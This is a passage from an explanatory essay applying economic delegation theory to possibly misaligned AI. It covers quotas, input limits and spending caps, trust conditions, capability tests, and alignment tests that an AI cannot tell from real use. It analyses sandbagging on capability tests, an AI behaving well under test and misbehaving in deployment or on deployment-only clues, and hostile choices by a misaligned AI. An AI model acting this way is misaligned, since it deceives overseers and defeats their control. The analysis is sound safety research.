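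This defence fails when the success rate is closer to one half. Suppose 40% of a group benefit, and the attribute divides the group into the 40% who benefit and the 60% who don't. A misaligned AI can report that two-thirds of the larger part benefit and nobody in the smaller part does. This matches the known rate of 40%, so the hospital treats the larger part and gets −0.6. To prevent this, the hospital would have to choose an attribute that singles out less than 20% of the group, which would roughly halve the gain from an aligned AI. By its April 2026 version, *Friend or Foe* had replaced this arrangement with quotas. With a quota of 40%, the AI can still choose the wrong patients, but it can't get more than 40% of the group treated, so the worst case is −0.4.

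### Limiting what the inputs can reveal

The second safeguard is to restrict the AI's inputs by withholding some, making others less precise, or using techniques designed to protect privacy. In the model, the hospital sets a floor and a ceiling on the chance of benefit that the inputs can reveal for any patient. With a floor of 1/3, for example, nothing the AI sees can show that a patient's chance is below 1/3.

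Take a group of 18 patients, 8 of whom benefit, and suppose α is only 3/8. With unrestricted inputs and a quota of 8, the payoff is +8 or −8, and the weighted total is −2, so the hospital would do better to treat nobody. Now suppose it sets a floor of 1/3 and no ceiling. At their most informative, the inputs identify 3 patients who certainly benefit and give the other 15 a chance of 1/3 each. The hospital sets a quota of 3. An aligned AI picks the 3 certain patients, for +3. A misaligned AI picks 3 of the others, of whom one benefits on average and two don't, for −1. The weighted total is

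3/8 × 3 − 5/8 × 1 = 0.5.

The hospital can thus gain from an AI that is more likely to be misaligned than aligned.

A ceiling would not help here. Suppose the hospital also prevented the inputs from showing that any patient's chance was above 5/6. With a quota of 3, the payoff would fall to +2 with an aligned AI and stay at −1 with a misaligned one. With a quota of 4, the payoffs would fall to about +2.7 and about −1.3. A ceiling mainly stops an aligned AI from finding the best choices, whereas a floor protects patients from a misaligned AI by making the worst choices less bad.

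In groups where most patients benefit, the limits are reversed. Without the AI, the hospital would treat everyone in these groups, so the AI's job is to find patients who should not have the treatment. The hospital allows inputs that show a patient certainly won't benefit, but limits how clearly they can show that a patient will. This stops a misaligned AI from identifying the patients most certain to benefit and denying them treatment.

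For a group with p below 1/2 and a floor f, the largest share of patients that the inputs can identify as certain to benefit is (p − f)/(1 − f), which is also the best quota. The hospital's weighted payoff is

(p − f)/(1 − f) − 2(1 − α)(p − f).

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives

f = 1 − √[(1 − p) / (2(1 − α))],

as long as this lies between 0 and p. The table applies the formula to the group in which 30% benefit.

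| Alignment probability α | Best floor | Quota | Best case | Worst case | Weighted payoff | Weighted payoff with no input limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 24% | 8% | +0.083 | −0.044 | 0.007 | 0 (treat nobody) |
| 0.50 | 16% | 16% | +0.163 | −0.110 | 0.027 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 6% | 25% | +0.252 | −0.219 | 0.063 | 0.060 |
| 0.65 | none | 30% | +0.300 | −0.300 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The limits help most when α is near 1/2, but even then the gain is small compared with the 0.3 that a perfectly reliable AI would bring.

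The hospital also has to know how much the inputs can reveal without knowing what they mean. This is an awkward combination, but the hospital may have medical grounds for such a belief. The September version gives the example of ablation, a treatment for irregular heartbeat. A doctor might think that some patterns of episodes could be strong evidence for ablation but that none could rule it out.

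But two inputs that reveal little separately can reveal a lot together, and Fudenberg and Liang stress that AI systems find patterns that their users cannot check. They leave open how to derive the limits from real data. If the hospital is wrong about the floor in the group of 18, and the inputs can identify patients with no chance of benefiting, a misaligned AI makes it lose 3 instead of 1, and the weighted total falls from 0.5 to −0.75.

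### Which groups to hand over first

When the AI's inputs are unrestricted, the hospital starts using it at the same value of α in every group. Once the hospital can limit the inputs, it should start with groups whose success rate is near 50%.

This is because the patients' chances have to average out to p, so the floor can never be above p. If only 10% of a group benefit, a misaligned AI can always find patients with a chance of 10% or less, and treating one of them costs at least 0.8 on average. If 44% benefit, the hospital can raise the floor almost to 44%, and the same mistake then costs little more than 0.11. In either group, treating a patient who certainly benefits gains 1. For p below 1/2, the AI is worth using when

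α > (1 − 2p) / (2 − 2p).

Fudenberg and Liang illustrate the ordering with three age groups. The thresholds below follow from their formulas.

| Age group | Share who benefit | Policy without the AI | Use the AI if α is above | Stop limiting its inputs if α is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44% | Treat nobody | 10% | 72% |
| 40–75 | 70% | Treat everyone | 29% | 65% |
| Over 75 | 10% | Treat nobody | 44% | 55% |

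The hospital should hand the youngest group over to the AI first, but lift the limits on the AI in that group last. At a threshold of 10%, the hospital would let the AI see almost nothing and treat almost nobody, so the threshold is less reckless than it sounds. Even at α = 20%, the gain in the youngest group is only about 3 successful treatments per thousand patients, after subtracting needless treatments.

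The ordering is centred on 50% because the loss from a needless treatment equals the gain from a successful one. If the loss were three times the gain, treatment would be worthwhile only for patients with at least a 75% chance of benefiting, and the ordering would depend on each group's distance from 75%.

### Can the hospital enforce a quota?

Fudenberg and Liang assume the hospital can fix treatment rates because totals are easier to audit than individual decisions. They point out that US regulators already look at hiring and loan approval rates by group. But those regulators use the rates to decide where to investigate, which is weaker than stopping an AI once it reaches its quota.

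In the model, the hospital carries out the treatments itself, so it can stop when it reaches the quota. The quota is less secure if the AI books the operations, keeps the records, or decides which group a patient belongs to.

Small breaches of the quota do little damage. If a misaligned AI can exceed the 30% quota by 5 percentage points without anyone noticing, the worst case with unrestricted inputs is −0.35, and the AI is worth using when α is above 54% instead of 50%. A mistake about the success rate matters more. If only 20% of the group benefit and the hospital still sets a quota of 30%, an aligned AI has to treat an extra 10% who don't benefit. Its payoff is then +0.1 and a misaligned AI's is −0.3, so α would have to be above 75%.

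The hospital could reduce this problem by letting the AI treat *up to* 30% of the group. An aligned AI would then stop at 20%, and the threshold would be 60%. An upper limit also helps if the inputs are useless. When 30% of patients benefit, an AI that must fill a 30% quota without useful information gets −0.12, whether or not it is aligned. With only an upper limit, an aligned AI would treat nobody. The best and worst cases in the original example stay the same, since an aligned AI would still treat the 30% who benefit and a misaligned one would still use every place. For groups where most patients benefit, the equivalent is a minimum number of treatments.

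### Is a misaligned AI really an enemy?

In Fudenberg and Liang's model, a misaligned AI always does as much harm as it can. But they say that a misaligned AI need not be malicious. For example, its developers may have trained it on a measurable stand-in for what they wanted.

Suppose instead that a misaligned AI fills the 30% quota at random. The hospital then gets −0.12 instead of −0.3, and the AI is worth using when α is above 29%, even with unrestricted inputs. The hospital could reach the same threshold against a hostile AI by limiting its inputs, because under the tightest limits the worst possible choices are hardly worse than random ones. An AI that pursued a reasonable stand-in for the hospital's goal might do better still. If half the patients it picked benefited, the hospital would be no worse off than without it.

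Input limits therefore lower the payoff substantially if misaligned AIs are merely careless. At α = 1/2, the limits in the table raise the weighted payoff from 0 to 0.027 if a misaligned AI is hostile, but lower it from 0.09 to 0.049 if it picks at random. If these are the only two possibilities, the limits are worthwhile only if at least 61% of misaligned AIs would be hostile. In the earlier budget example at α = 0.9, a trust region was worthwhile if one in six would be hostile. The quota itself has a much smaller downside, since it doesn't lower the payoff when the AI is aligned and the hospital knows the success rate.

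Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned AIs to future work. A hospital that wants to account for them has to specify what goal such an AI would pursue and how well.

### Trusting an AI with every decision or with one kind

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) takes this more detailed approach. The principal assigns probabilities to how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its *reach*, meaning which actions are open to it and so which decisions it will face. The principal then compares the expected result of delegating with that of deciding alone.

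The answer depends heavily on how many kinds of decision the principal hands over. Suppose first that it would let the agent make any decision whatever. If the two share the same values, a theorem by Dorst and colleagues (2021) shows that this is reasonable only under a condition called *total trust*:

E[X | the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t.

In words, whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, it must come to expect the same.

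Herrmann and colleagues prove that if the principal's and agent's values may differ, the principal must also agree with the agent's preferences. Once the principal knows what the agent believes and wants, it must never prefer one action to another unless the agent does too. A single disagreement breaks this condition, because the principal might face that choice.

The manager with b = 0.1 fails the test. If the right budget is 0.52 and the only options are 0.5 and 0.6, head office prefers 0.5 and she prefers 0.6. Head office still does far better by letting her set the budget freely than by acting alone, so it can trust her with this kind of decision without trusting her with every decision.

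Differences in belief can have the same effect. Suppose the principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and will be offered a bet that costs x and pays 1 if it rains. The AI always gives rain either a 60% or a 40% chance. The principal believes these forecasts are far too cautious, and that it always rains when the AI gives 60% and never rains when it gives 40%. The principal should let the AI decide whether to take the bet, whatever x is. If x is below 0.4 or above 0.6, the AI does what the principal would have done alone. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, the AI takes the bet only when it gives rain a 60% chance, which is when the principal believes rain is certain.

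Yet the principal could not trust this AI with every possible bet. For example, a bet might cost 0.9 and be called off unless the AI gives rain a 60% chance. The principal believes this bet can never lose and values it at 0.05, but the AI would turn it down because it expects to lose 0.3.

### Accuracy and alignment in one choice

Herrmann and colleagues also consider a choice in which accuracy and alignment conflict. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it closed and get nothing. The average is 2, so on her own she opens it. Bob can first rule out one of the two values not in the box. If he shares Alice's aims, he leaves the box closed if he rules out 8, because −5 and 3 average −1. Otherwise he opens it. Alice then gets 2.33 on average.

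Suppose that Bob is biased. Half the time he values opening the box at 4 more than Alice does, and half the time at 3 less. In the first case he ignores his information and always opens it, so Alice gets 2. In the second he opens it only when −5 is ruled out, and she gets 1.83. Her average of 1.92 is slightly less than she would get alone. But she does better to delegate if there is at least a 20% chance that Bob shares her aims. The threshold is low because his biases do limited damage. A hostile Bob could do more by using the same information to open the box mainly when it was likely to contain −5.

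### When the AI can do more than the principal

In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Bob can reach two boxes that she can't. Each faces one box drawn at random from those they can reach, and opens it if its average is not negative.

| Box | Equally likely contents | Average | Opened? | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Yes | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Yes | Both |
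| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | No | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Yes | Bob |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Yes | Bob |

Alice gets an average of (2 + 0 + 0)/3, or 0.67, if she acts alone and (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5, or 1.90, if she delegates. She would still gain from delegating if Bob charged a fee below 1.23, even though the fee puts their interests in conflict.

Instead of the average payoff, Herrmann and colleagues use a score that adds up the losses from wrong decisions and subtracts the gains from right ones, so lower is better. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob −1.57, which also favours delegation. But the average payoff is the safer guide, because the score counts a missed gain as a loss, so it can rule out an agent who would bring a higher average payoff but miss more opportunities.

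An agent's greater reach can also do harm. Suppose Bob can reach a sixth box that would cost Alice 50. An aligned Bob leaves it closed, and she gets 1.58 on average. If a misaligned Bob would open it but otherwise chooses as before, she gets −6.75 on average. She should then delegate only if α is above 89%. Herrmann and colleagues mention manipulation and high-stakes automated negotiation as things an AI might do that its principal could not.

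### What the principal has to know

In these terms, the hospital's quota limits the AI's reach, and its input limits reduce the AI's accuracy. The hospital accepts a less capable AI because it can't be sure of the AI's values. To set the limits, it needs to know each group's success rate and how much the inputs can reveal, but it doesn't need to predict a misaligned AI's preferences. It can learn the success rates from patients whom doctors treated before the AI arrived, so a misaligned AI could not have distorted them.

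Alice doesn't have to enforce anything, but she has to predict Bob's behaviour in detail. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could instead learn from experience, by trying both delegating and acting alone and shifting towards whichever works better. They acknowledge that this is less useful when the stakes are high. An AI may also behave well during the trials just to build credibility.

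Reach may be the hardest of the three to judge, because the principal has to foresee actions it could not take itself. If Alice had never heard of the sixth box, she would expect 1.90 from delegating and would hand over the decision at any α, but at α = 0.8 her true average would be −0.08. If she can limit which boxes Bob may open, much as a cap limits an AI's actions, she can exclude the sixth box without knowing it exists.

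## Setting an AI's permissions when its bias and abilities are uncertain

A company that puts an AI in charge of a budget usually has to set a spending limit before it knows how much the AI would overspend, and often before it knows how much the AI can do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies both problems by making the agent in the uniform-quadratic example an AI. The cap on the agent's actions can represent a limit on what the AI may spend, do with its tools, or authorise.

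Head office knows the direction of this AI's bias, because b is never below zero. But training pushes an AI's preferences in some direction without fixing them exactly, so head office doesn't know the size of the bias and can only assign a probability to each possible value.

### One cap for an unknown bias

When the bias b is known, raising the cap c slightly changes head office's loss at the rate b² − (1 − c)². The best cap is 1 − b, where this rate is zero. Only the b² term depends on the bias.

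With an unknown bias, head office therefore only has to replace b² with its average. The average of a square equals the squared mean plus the variance, so the best cap is

c = 1 − √(b̄² + σ²),

where b̄ is the average bias and σ² is its variance. The formula holds as long as this cap is no lower than the largest possible bias. Writing m for b̄² + σ², the loss is

m − (2/3)m√m − (2/3)E[b³].

Uncertainty about b lowers the cap. If head office knows that b is 0.3, the cap is 0.7. If b is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, its average is still 0.3, but the average of b² is 0.13 and the cap falls to 0.64. The table shows the losses in the second case, calculated from the formulas above.

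| Arrangement | Loss if b = 0.1 | Loss if b = 0.5 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Full handover | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.130 |
| One cap of 0.64 | 0.021 | 0.092 | 0.057 |
| The right cap for each bias (0.9 or 0.5) | 0.009 | 0.083 | 0.046 |

If head office could only hand over the decision or keep it, it would do better without this AI. With the cap, the AI reduces the loss by about a third. The cap is too tight for the less biased AI and too loose for the more biased one, so head office would gain another 0.011 if it knew which it had.

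A small chance of a large bias calls for a much looser cap. If the AI has a 90% chance of being unbiased and a 10% chance of a bias of 0.5, the cap is 0.84 and the loss is 0.014. The loss was 0.019 with a trust region at α = 0.9, where a misaligned AI always pushed for the largest budget. Head office does better here because it knows that a misaligned AI's preferred budget is only 0.5 too high.

### Why asking the AI about its bias doesn't help

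If each permitted set is a cap, head office cannot learn the AI's bias by letting it choose among several sets. Every AI picks the highest cap, because that cap allows everything the others allow.

More complicated sets fail for a related reason. Suppose head office offers a cap of 0.9, meant for the AI with b = 0.1. To keep the AI with b = 0.5 from taking it, head office must offer that AI something it likes at least as much. Even a fixed budget of 1, the AI's favourite for the average state, isn't enough, because the average squared distance between the budget and the AI's ideal would be 0.083, compared with 0.072 under the cap. Head office would have to offer the more biased AI very high budgets, which are the ones it least wants that AI to choose.

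Bergemann and colleagues turn this into a proof. They start with any menu and, for each possible bias, replace the set that the AI would pick with a cap that the AI likes equally well. Head office never does worse with the replacement. These replacement caps can't fall as the bias rises, because a more biased AI could always have picked the set meant for a less biased one. But head office's ideal caps do fall as the bias rises. So some single cap lies between the replacement cap and the ideal cap whatever the bias, and moving every AI to it never leaves head office worse off.

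The proof relies on squared losses. This fits the finding in Tanner's *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (2018) that a single cap is best for any distribution of agents' preferences if the principal's payoff is concave enough.

The single cap also requires head office to put probabilities on the possible biases. *Delegation without Priors* considers a headquarters that knows only the largest bias its manager might have and has no view of how likely each state is. The rule with the best worst case is the one it would use for a manager who certainly has that largest bias. If head office followed the same approach here, it would set the cap at 0.5. Its loss if the bias turned out to be 0.5 would fall from 0.092 to 0.083, but its average loss would rise from 0.057 to 0.065.

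### A less biased AI or a more predictable one

Developers can try to lower an AI's average bias or narrow the range of biases it might have. Bergemann and colleagues measure this range by the variance of the bias, σ², and call an AI more interpretable when σ² is smaller.

The cap depends only on the sum b̄² + σ², so reducing the AI's average bias and reducing the uncertainty about its bias are substitutes. The AI whose bias is 0.1 or 0.5 gets the same cap as one whose bias is known to be 0.36. A developer that wants a looser cap for its AI can work on whichever is easier to reduce.

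However, they are complements in value, because progress on one makes progress on the other worth more. This happens only because of the cap. Under full handover the loss is b̄² + σ², so a given cut in variance always reduces the loss by the same amount. The next table, also calculated from the formulas, shows the effect under the best cap when the bias is equally likely to be 0.15 above or below its average.

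| Average bias | Possible biases | Best cap | Loss | Loss if the bias is certainly the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 or 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.0378 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 or 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.0558 | 0.0540 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 or 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.0699 | 0.0747 |

Removing the uncertainty would reduce the loss by 0.0225 in every row under full handover. Under the best cap, it reduces the loss by about 0.008 when the average bias is 0.2 but only 0.002 when it is 0.3. A less biased AI gets a looser cap, which makes it more valuable to know how the AI will use its extra freedom. Likewise, lowering the average bias from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces the loss by 0.025 when the bias is certain but only 0.018 when it is uncertain.

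In the last row, removing the uncertainty raises the loss. Compared with a bias of exactly 0.4, a bias of 0.25 lowers the loss by 0.023, while a bias of 0.55 raises it by 0.014. An AI with a bias of 0.4 is already at the cap in most states, so increasing its bias changes its choices little, while reducing it changes them a lot. Bergemann and colleagues show that, for symmetric distributions of bias, a small reduction in uncertainty raises the loss whenever the cap is below twice the average bias.

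This comparison is between two ways of training an AI, one that always produces a bias of 0.4 and one that produces 0.25 or 0.55. It doesn't show that head office is sometimes better off knowing less about the AI it has. If that AI was trained the second way, head office gains by finding out which bias it has. It could then set a cap of 0.75 for a bias of 0.25 or fix the budget at 0.5 for a bias of 0.55, which would reduce its average loss from 0.070 to 0.063. The word "interpretability" blurs the distinction between choosing how to train an AI and learning the bias of a particular one. Researchers who examine a particular AI to find out what it is aiming for are trying to learn its actual bias. Their work can't make head office's choice of cap worse, because head office can always ignore what they find.

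The cap also affects which AI a developer should build. In one of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, training can lower the average bias from 0.36 to as little as 0.26, but each further reduction makes the AI's actual bias more uncertain. A developer that expects full handover would stop at an average of 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.11. One that expects the best cap would continue to an average of 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.20, because the cap limits the damage if the AI's bias turns out to be large.

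### Permissions that depend on capability tests

The discussion so far assumed that the AI could take any action. In practice, developers also don't know exactly what a new AI can do, and they test it before deciding what to allow. Bergemann and colleagues cite the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which require stronger safeguards or evidence of safety for models with more dangerous abilities. If an AI would get more freedom by scoring lower on these tests, it has a reason to underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

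An AI system can behave well in tests and misbehave elsewhere without understanding the tests. If developers retrain or remove the systems they catch misbehaving, the remaining systems may be ones that misbehave only where developers don't check.

In the model, an AI's ability is the highest action it can carry out. For instance, an AI with ability 0.8 can't place orders worth more than 0.8. The central assumption is that an AI can hide ability by failing a test on purpose but can't pass a test that is beyond it, so its test score is only a lower bound on its ability.

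If a score of 0.8 earned a higher cap than a score of 1, an AI that could score 1 would score 0.8 instead. Head office must therefore set caps that never fall as the score rises. Any schedule that meets this condition works, because an AI then cannot get a higher cap by underperforming.

Whether the restriction matters depends on how ability and bias are related. Suppose head office may have either a weak AI, with ability 0.8, or a strong one, with ability 1, and the two are equally likely. The table gives two possibilities, one where the weak AI is more biased and one where the strong AI is. (Bergemann and colleagues let ability vary continuously; these figures apply their reasoning to two AIs.)

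| Bias of the weak and strong AI | Ideal caps | Loss if head office knows the ability | Loss with a test | Loss with one cap and no test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.047 |
| 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

In the first row, bias falls with ability, as it would if more capable systems came to share human values. The weak AI would prefer the strong AI's cap of 0.9, but it can't pass the test. The strong AI could fail on purpose, but that would lower its cap to 0.6. Head office can therefore set its ideal cap for each AI, so testing works as well as knowing each AI's ability.

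In the second row, bias rises with ability. Head office would like to leave the weak AI free to use all its ability and hold the strong one to 0.6, but the strong AI would then fail the test and get 0.8. The best that head office can do is to give both a cap of 0.71 whatever they score, so the test adds nothing. When there are many levels of ability, this common cap depends only on the AIs that are able to reach it:

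c = 1 − √(average of b² among AIs with ability above c).

AIs too weak to reach the cap don't affect its level because it never restricts them. Suppose ability is evenly spread from 0.5 to 1 and bias rises steadily with it from 0.1 to 0.3. The common cap is then 0.75, and half of the AIs are too weak to reach it.

The relation between bias and ability can also be mixed. Weak systems may be too simple to have much bias, intermediate ones badly biased, and the strongest well aligned. Suppose the example also includes an intermediate AI with ability 0.9 and a bias of 0.4, while the weak and strong AIs each have a bias of 0.1. The intermediate AI can pass itself off as weak but not as strong. Head office should give the weak and intermediate AIs the same cap of 0.71 and raise it to 0.9 for an AI that proves it is strong. If the three AIs are equally likely, the loss is 0.034, compared with 0.036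 under one cap for all three and 0.031 if head office knew each AI's ability. In general, wherever the ideal cap would fall as ability rises, head office merges neighbouring levels of ability and bases their shared cap on the average of their squared biases.

Ability tests are thus most useful for deciding when to loosen limits. This complicates the safety policies mentioned above, which tighten conditions as ability rises because they are based on how much harm a model could do, not on its bias. A high score is still good evidence of a dangerous ability, but a low score is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing if the AI would lose freedom by scoring high.

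Head office must also commit to the schedule before the test. In the mixed case, an intermediate AI that honestly scores 0.9 reveals that its bias is 0.4, and head office would then want to lower the AI's cap from 0.71 to 0.6. An AI that expected this would score 0.8 instead.

The figures also depend on head office knowing what bias goes with each level of ability. That is a lot to know about a new kind of system, and testing ability alone can't confirm it. Bergemann and colleagues consider only caps in this part of their analysis. They note that other permitted sets can sometimes do slightly better, though caps came close to the best in their simulations.

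### Testing for alignment

A test of ability is only indirect evidence about bias. Head office would prefer to test the AI's aims, but a misaligned AI that knows it is being tested will behave well until the test ends. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) ask what a principal can learn if the AI can't tell a test from the real task.

In this model, the principal can only decide whether to use the AI. It can't restrict the AI's options or punish it. The principal first gives the AI a series of simulated tasks that look exactly like the real one, and the AI remembers none of them. A developer could arrange this by running many copies of the AI from the same saved state. An aligned AI always behaves well. A misaligned AI gains R if it misbehaves in the real task, loses 1 if it behaves well there, and gets nothing if the principal rejects it.

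Suppose the principal uses the AI only if it behaves well in all N tests. A misaligned AI that always misbehaves never reaches the real task, and one that always behaves well gains nothing from reaching it. Since it can't tell the occasions apart, its best plan is to behave well with the same probability p each time. Its expected payoff is

pᴺ × [R − (R + 1)p],

which is highest at p = NR/[(N + 1)(R + 1)].

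With R = 1 and a single test, p is 1/4, so the misaligned AI passes 25% of the time. With ten tests, it behaves well on each test 45% of the time, but passes all ten only about once in 2,700 attempts. It never behaves well more than half the time, however many tests there are, so enough tests will almost certainly expose it.

The uncertainty can also improve the AI's conduct in the real task. If R is 3, a misaligned AI gains enough from being used that it will accept behaving well up to 75% of the time. Suppose the principal gains 1 from good behaviour and loses 1 from bad. The principal could promise to use any AI that behaves well in just under 75% of a large number of tests, and would gain about 0.5 on average even from a misaligned one.

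The principal needs to commit in advance only for the second benefit, giving the AI a reason to behave well. Without a commitment, the principal would also want to use an AI that had narrowly failed, because that AI behaves well often enough to be worth using. The AI would then have less reason to behave well. Exposing misaligned AIs requires no commitment, because after enough good results the principal wants to use the AI anyway.

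If the AI does remember earlier tests, the principal can instead choose the number of tests at random, so that the AI can't be sure whether it is still being tested. This works only if the principal is firmly committed to the plan, because the plan sometimes requires releasing the AI when the principal knows that a misaligned one would certainly misbehave. Chen and colleagues show that, without commitment, tests of an AI with a perfect memory are worthless.

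The AI may also notice clues that it is in a test. Bergemann and colleagues cite a finding that leading models can distinguish test transcripts from real ones at rates well above chance. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will still expose a misaligned AI, provided every clue it might see in the real task also appears in tests with some minimum frequency. A clue that appears only in the real task would make the method fail, because the AI could wait for it before misbehaving.

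They add that the method suits only tasks that the principal can simulate convincingly and whose results it can check. It could check a mathematical proof but would find a long business plan much harder to judge. Head office could invent order books for which it knows the right budget, but they may look fake. A misaligned AI might also behave differently if it expected another system with similar aims to replace it after it failed.

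Such tests, where possible, would also help head office set caps. In the example with biases of 0.1 and 0.5, the menu fails because Bergemann and colleagues assume that an AI can freely claim either bias. If tests on invented order books revealed the bias, head office could set the right cap for each AI and reduce its loss from 0.057 to 0.046.

### What a single cap leaves out

The cap limits head office's loss even when the AI's bias is larger than head office expected. Suppose head office sets a cap of 0.64 and the AI wants the largest possible budget in every state. The AI then always spends 0.64, and the loss is 0.103, only a quarter more than without the AI. But a cap without a floor does not restrain an AI that wants to spend nothing, and the loss is then 0.333.

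A spending limit also fits the model better than the other permissions that Bergemann and colleagues mention. Budgets lie on a scale, so "everything up to 0.64" has a clear meaning. Tools have no natural order, and two that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. For example, an AI that can both read confidential files and send emails can leak the files, which it couldn't do with either permission alone.

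The model also leaves out the option of asking a person. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes letting an AI act freely within set limits and requiring it to ask for approval at their edge, with stricter conditions for more serious actions. This could help in the budget example. Suppose an AI that reaches the cap of 0.64 may request more, and a reviewer then works out the right budget and sets it. The AI will ask only when the right budget is above 0.64, because otherwise the review would lower its budget. It would therefore ask in 36% of cases, and the loss would fall from 0.057 to 0.041. Head office gains as long as each review adds less than about 0.043 to the loss. Review helps because the reviewer can find out the right budget without relying on the AI.

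Another simplification is that head office sets the permissions only once. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge in their preliminary draft that in practice it would revise them after seeing what the AI does. In Knowledge Problem's *What Transactive Energy Already Knows*, the economist Lynne Kiesling argues that testing an AI and then releasing it is a single slow feedback loop, with nothing to correct mistakes afterwards. She points to electricity markets in which household devices bid for power every few minutes, so the price rises whenever demand gets too high. In a year-long trial with more than a hundred households, such a market cut peak demand by 15 to 17%. But these markets correct behavior through payments, which delegation theory assumes are unavailable, and a later price rise can't reverse a purchase or a leak.

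*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes instead that an AI keep its permissions only while it meets certain measures of trust. A sudden drop in its reputation, or a sign of suspicious behaviour, would immediately cancel its access and that of any agents to which it had passed work. This would limit how long an AI could misuse its freedom once someone noticed. It would not stop an AI that behaved well until it faced a single decision large enough to be worth losing its permissions. Existing systems mostly do less than this. According to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), they base an AI's authority mainly on a fixed policy, the task or the user's intent, and not on whether earlier test results still apply.

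In the cap formula, σ² measures head office's uncertainty about a bias that the AI knows it has. An AI may instead be inconsistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits AI errors into squared bias, which comes from consistently pursuing the wrong objective, and variance, which comes from giving different answers on different attempts. If the AI overspends by 0.1 on some occasions and 0.5 on others, the best cap is still 0.64, because the average of b² is the same. But testing would be much less useful, because head office could learn how often each bias occurs but not which one the AI would have the next time it set a budget.

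## Whether the models' assumptions hold for AI systems

If an AI overspends by 0.1 on one attempt and by 0.5 on the next, it may not make sense to speak of its bias, as these models do. The models also assume that an AI stays within its limits and that its principal keeps its word. Events in 2026 bear on both assumptions.

### Stable preferences

Bergemann and colleagues consider two ways to justify treating an AI as an agent with preferences. One is to identify its preferences with the rewards that developers used to train it, but those rewards are so complex that the resulting preferences are often hard to discern. The other is an "as if" argument that economists often apply to people. If an AI's choices are coherent and stable, we can describe them as if it were maximising some payoff, whatever goes on inside it. An auctioneer, for example, can raise money without knowing how bidders'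 brains work. They expect this description to fit future AI systems better, because coherent systems are worth more commercially.

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put language models in the manager's position in the uniform-quadratic example. They told each model the state, its bias and the payoff rule, and asked for one message to the decision maker. They tested eight models on 200 states at each of five biases, with several wordings of the prompt, and collected nearly 40,000 messages. The table shows how much information the messages conveyed, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). It omits Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

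| Bias b | Most intervals possible in theory | Information conveyed, predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The students in Cai and Wang's experiment also revealed more than the theory allows, but the language models revealed even more. They mostly reported θ + b. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of θ + b. A decision maker who knows b can subtract it and learn the state almost exactly. Telling the models to maximise their payoff, instead of stressing honesty, made almost no difference.

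This behaviour is steady, and the "as if" description fits it well. But the bias came from the prompt, so the test doesn't show whether a bias learned in training would be as steady.

The study also does not show that the models would be honest when honesty left them worse off. The "decision maker" was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages, and it corrected for any constant exaggeration. With such a decision maker, an adviser with b = 0.12 loses 0.014 if it reveals the state and 0.050 if it names one of the two equilibrium intervals. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the models would not have gained by being vague.

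Some of the models could produce the equilibrium when told how many intervals it has. The four reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did. The reasoning models may have been recalling a textbook formula. When the prompt gave an impossibly large number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly named correct intervals instead, in 9% to 35% of its messages.

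A user who takes an adviser like this at face value chooses θ + b, as if she had handed over the decision. At b = 0.12 she loses 0.014, compared with 0.035 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium, so here a naive user does better than the theory's sophisticated user. That advantage might not last if developers trained advisers on what users did with the advice. If users learned to subtract b, such training would reward advisers for recommending more than θ + b.

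An AI's leanings may be too stable for an organisation that buys it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, gave AI systems 20 business scenarios with two options each, then changed the context in ways that could justify a different recommendation. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama from before and after alignment training and found that the training made the model much less able to change its recommendation. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were at least as rigid, though outsiders can't compare them with versions from before alignment training.

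Park measures how hard a recommendation is to reverse. If an AI recommends an option in a share p of attempts, the distribution of its recommendations has to move by at least

−½ ln[4p(1 − p)]

before the other option becomes as likely. This distance is 0.51 at p = 0.9 and 2.76 at p = 0.999. In Park's model, the vendor's training fixes how far the distribution can move, and the organisation's prompts can only use up that allowance. Park calls this "stacked delegation". Head office delegates to an AI whose limits another company has already set, and its managers remain responsible for the results.

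### Instructions that leave something out

An AI can also choose badly without any bias of its own. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of a traveller who asks an AI to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The AI buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. It follows her instruction, but she left out something she cared about.

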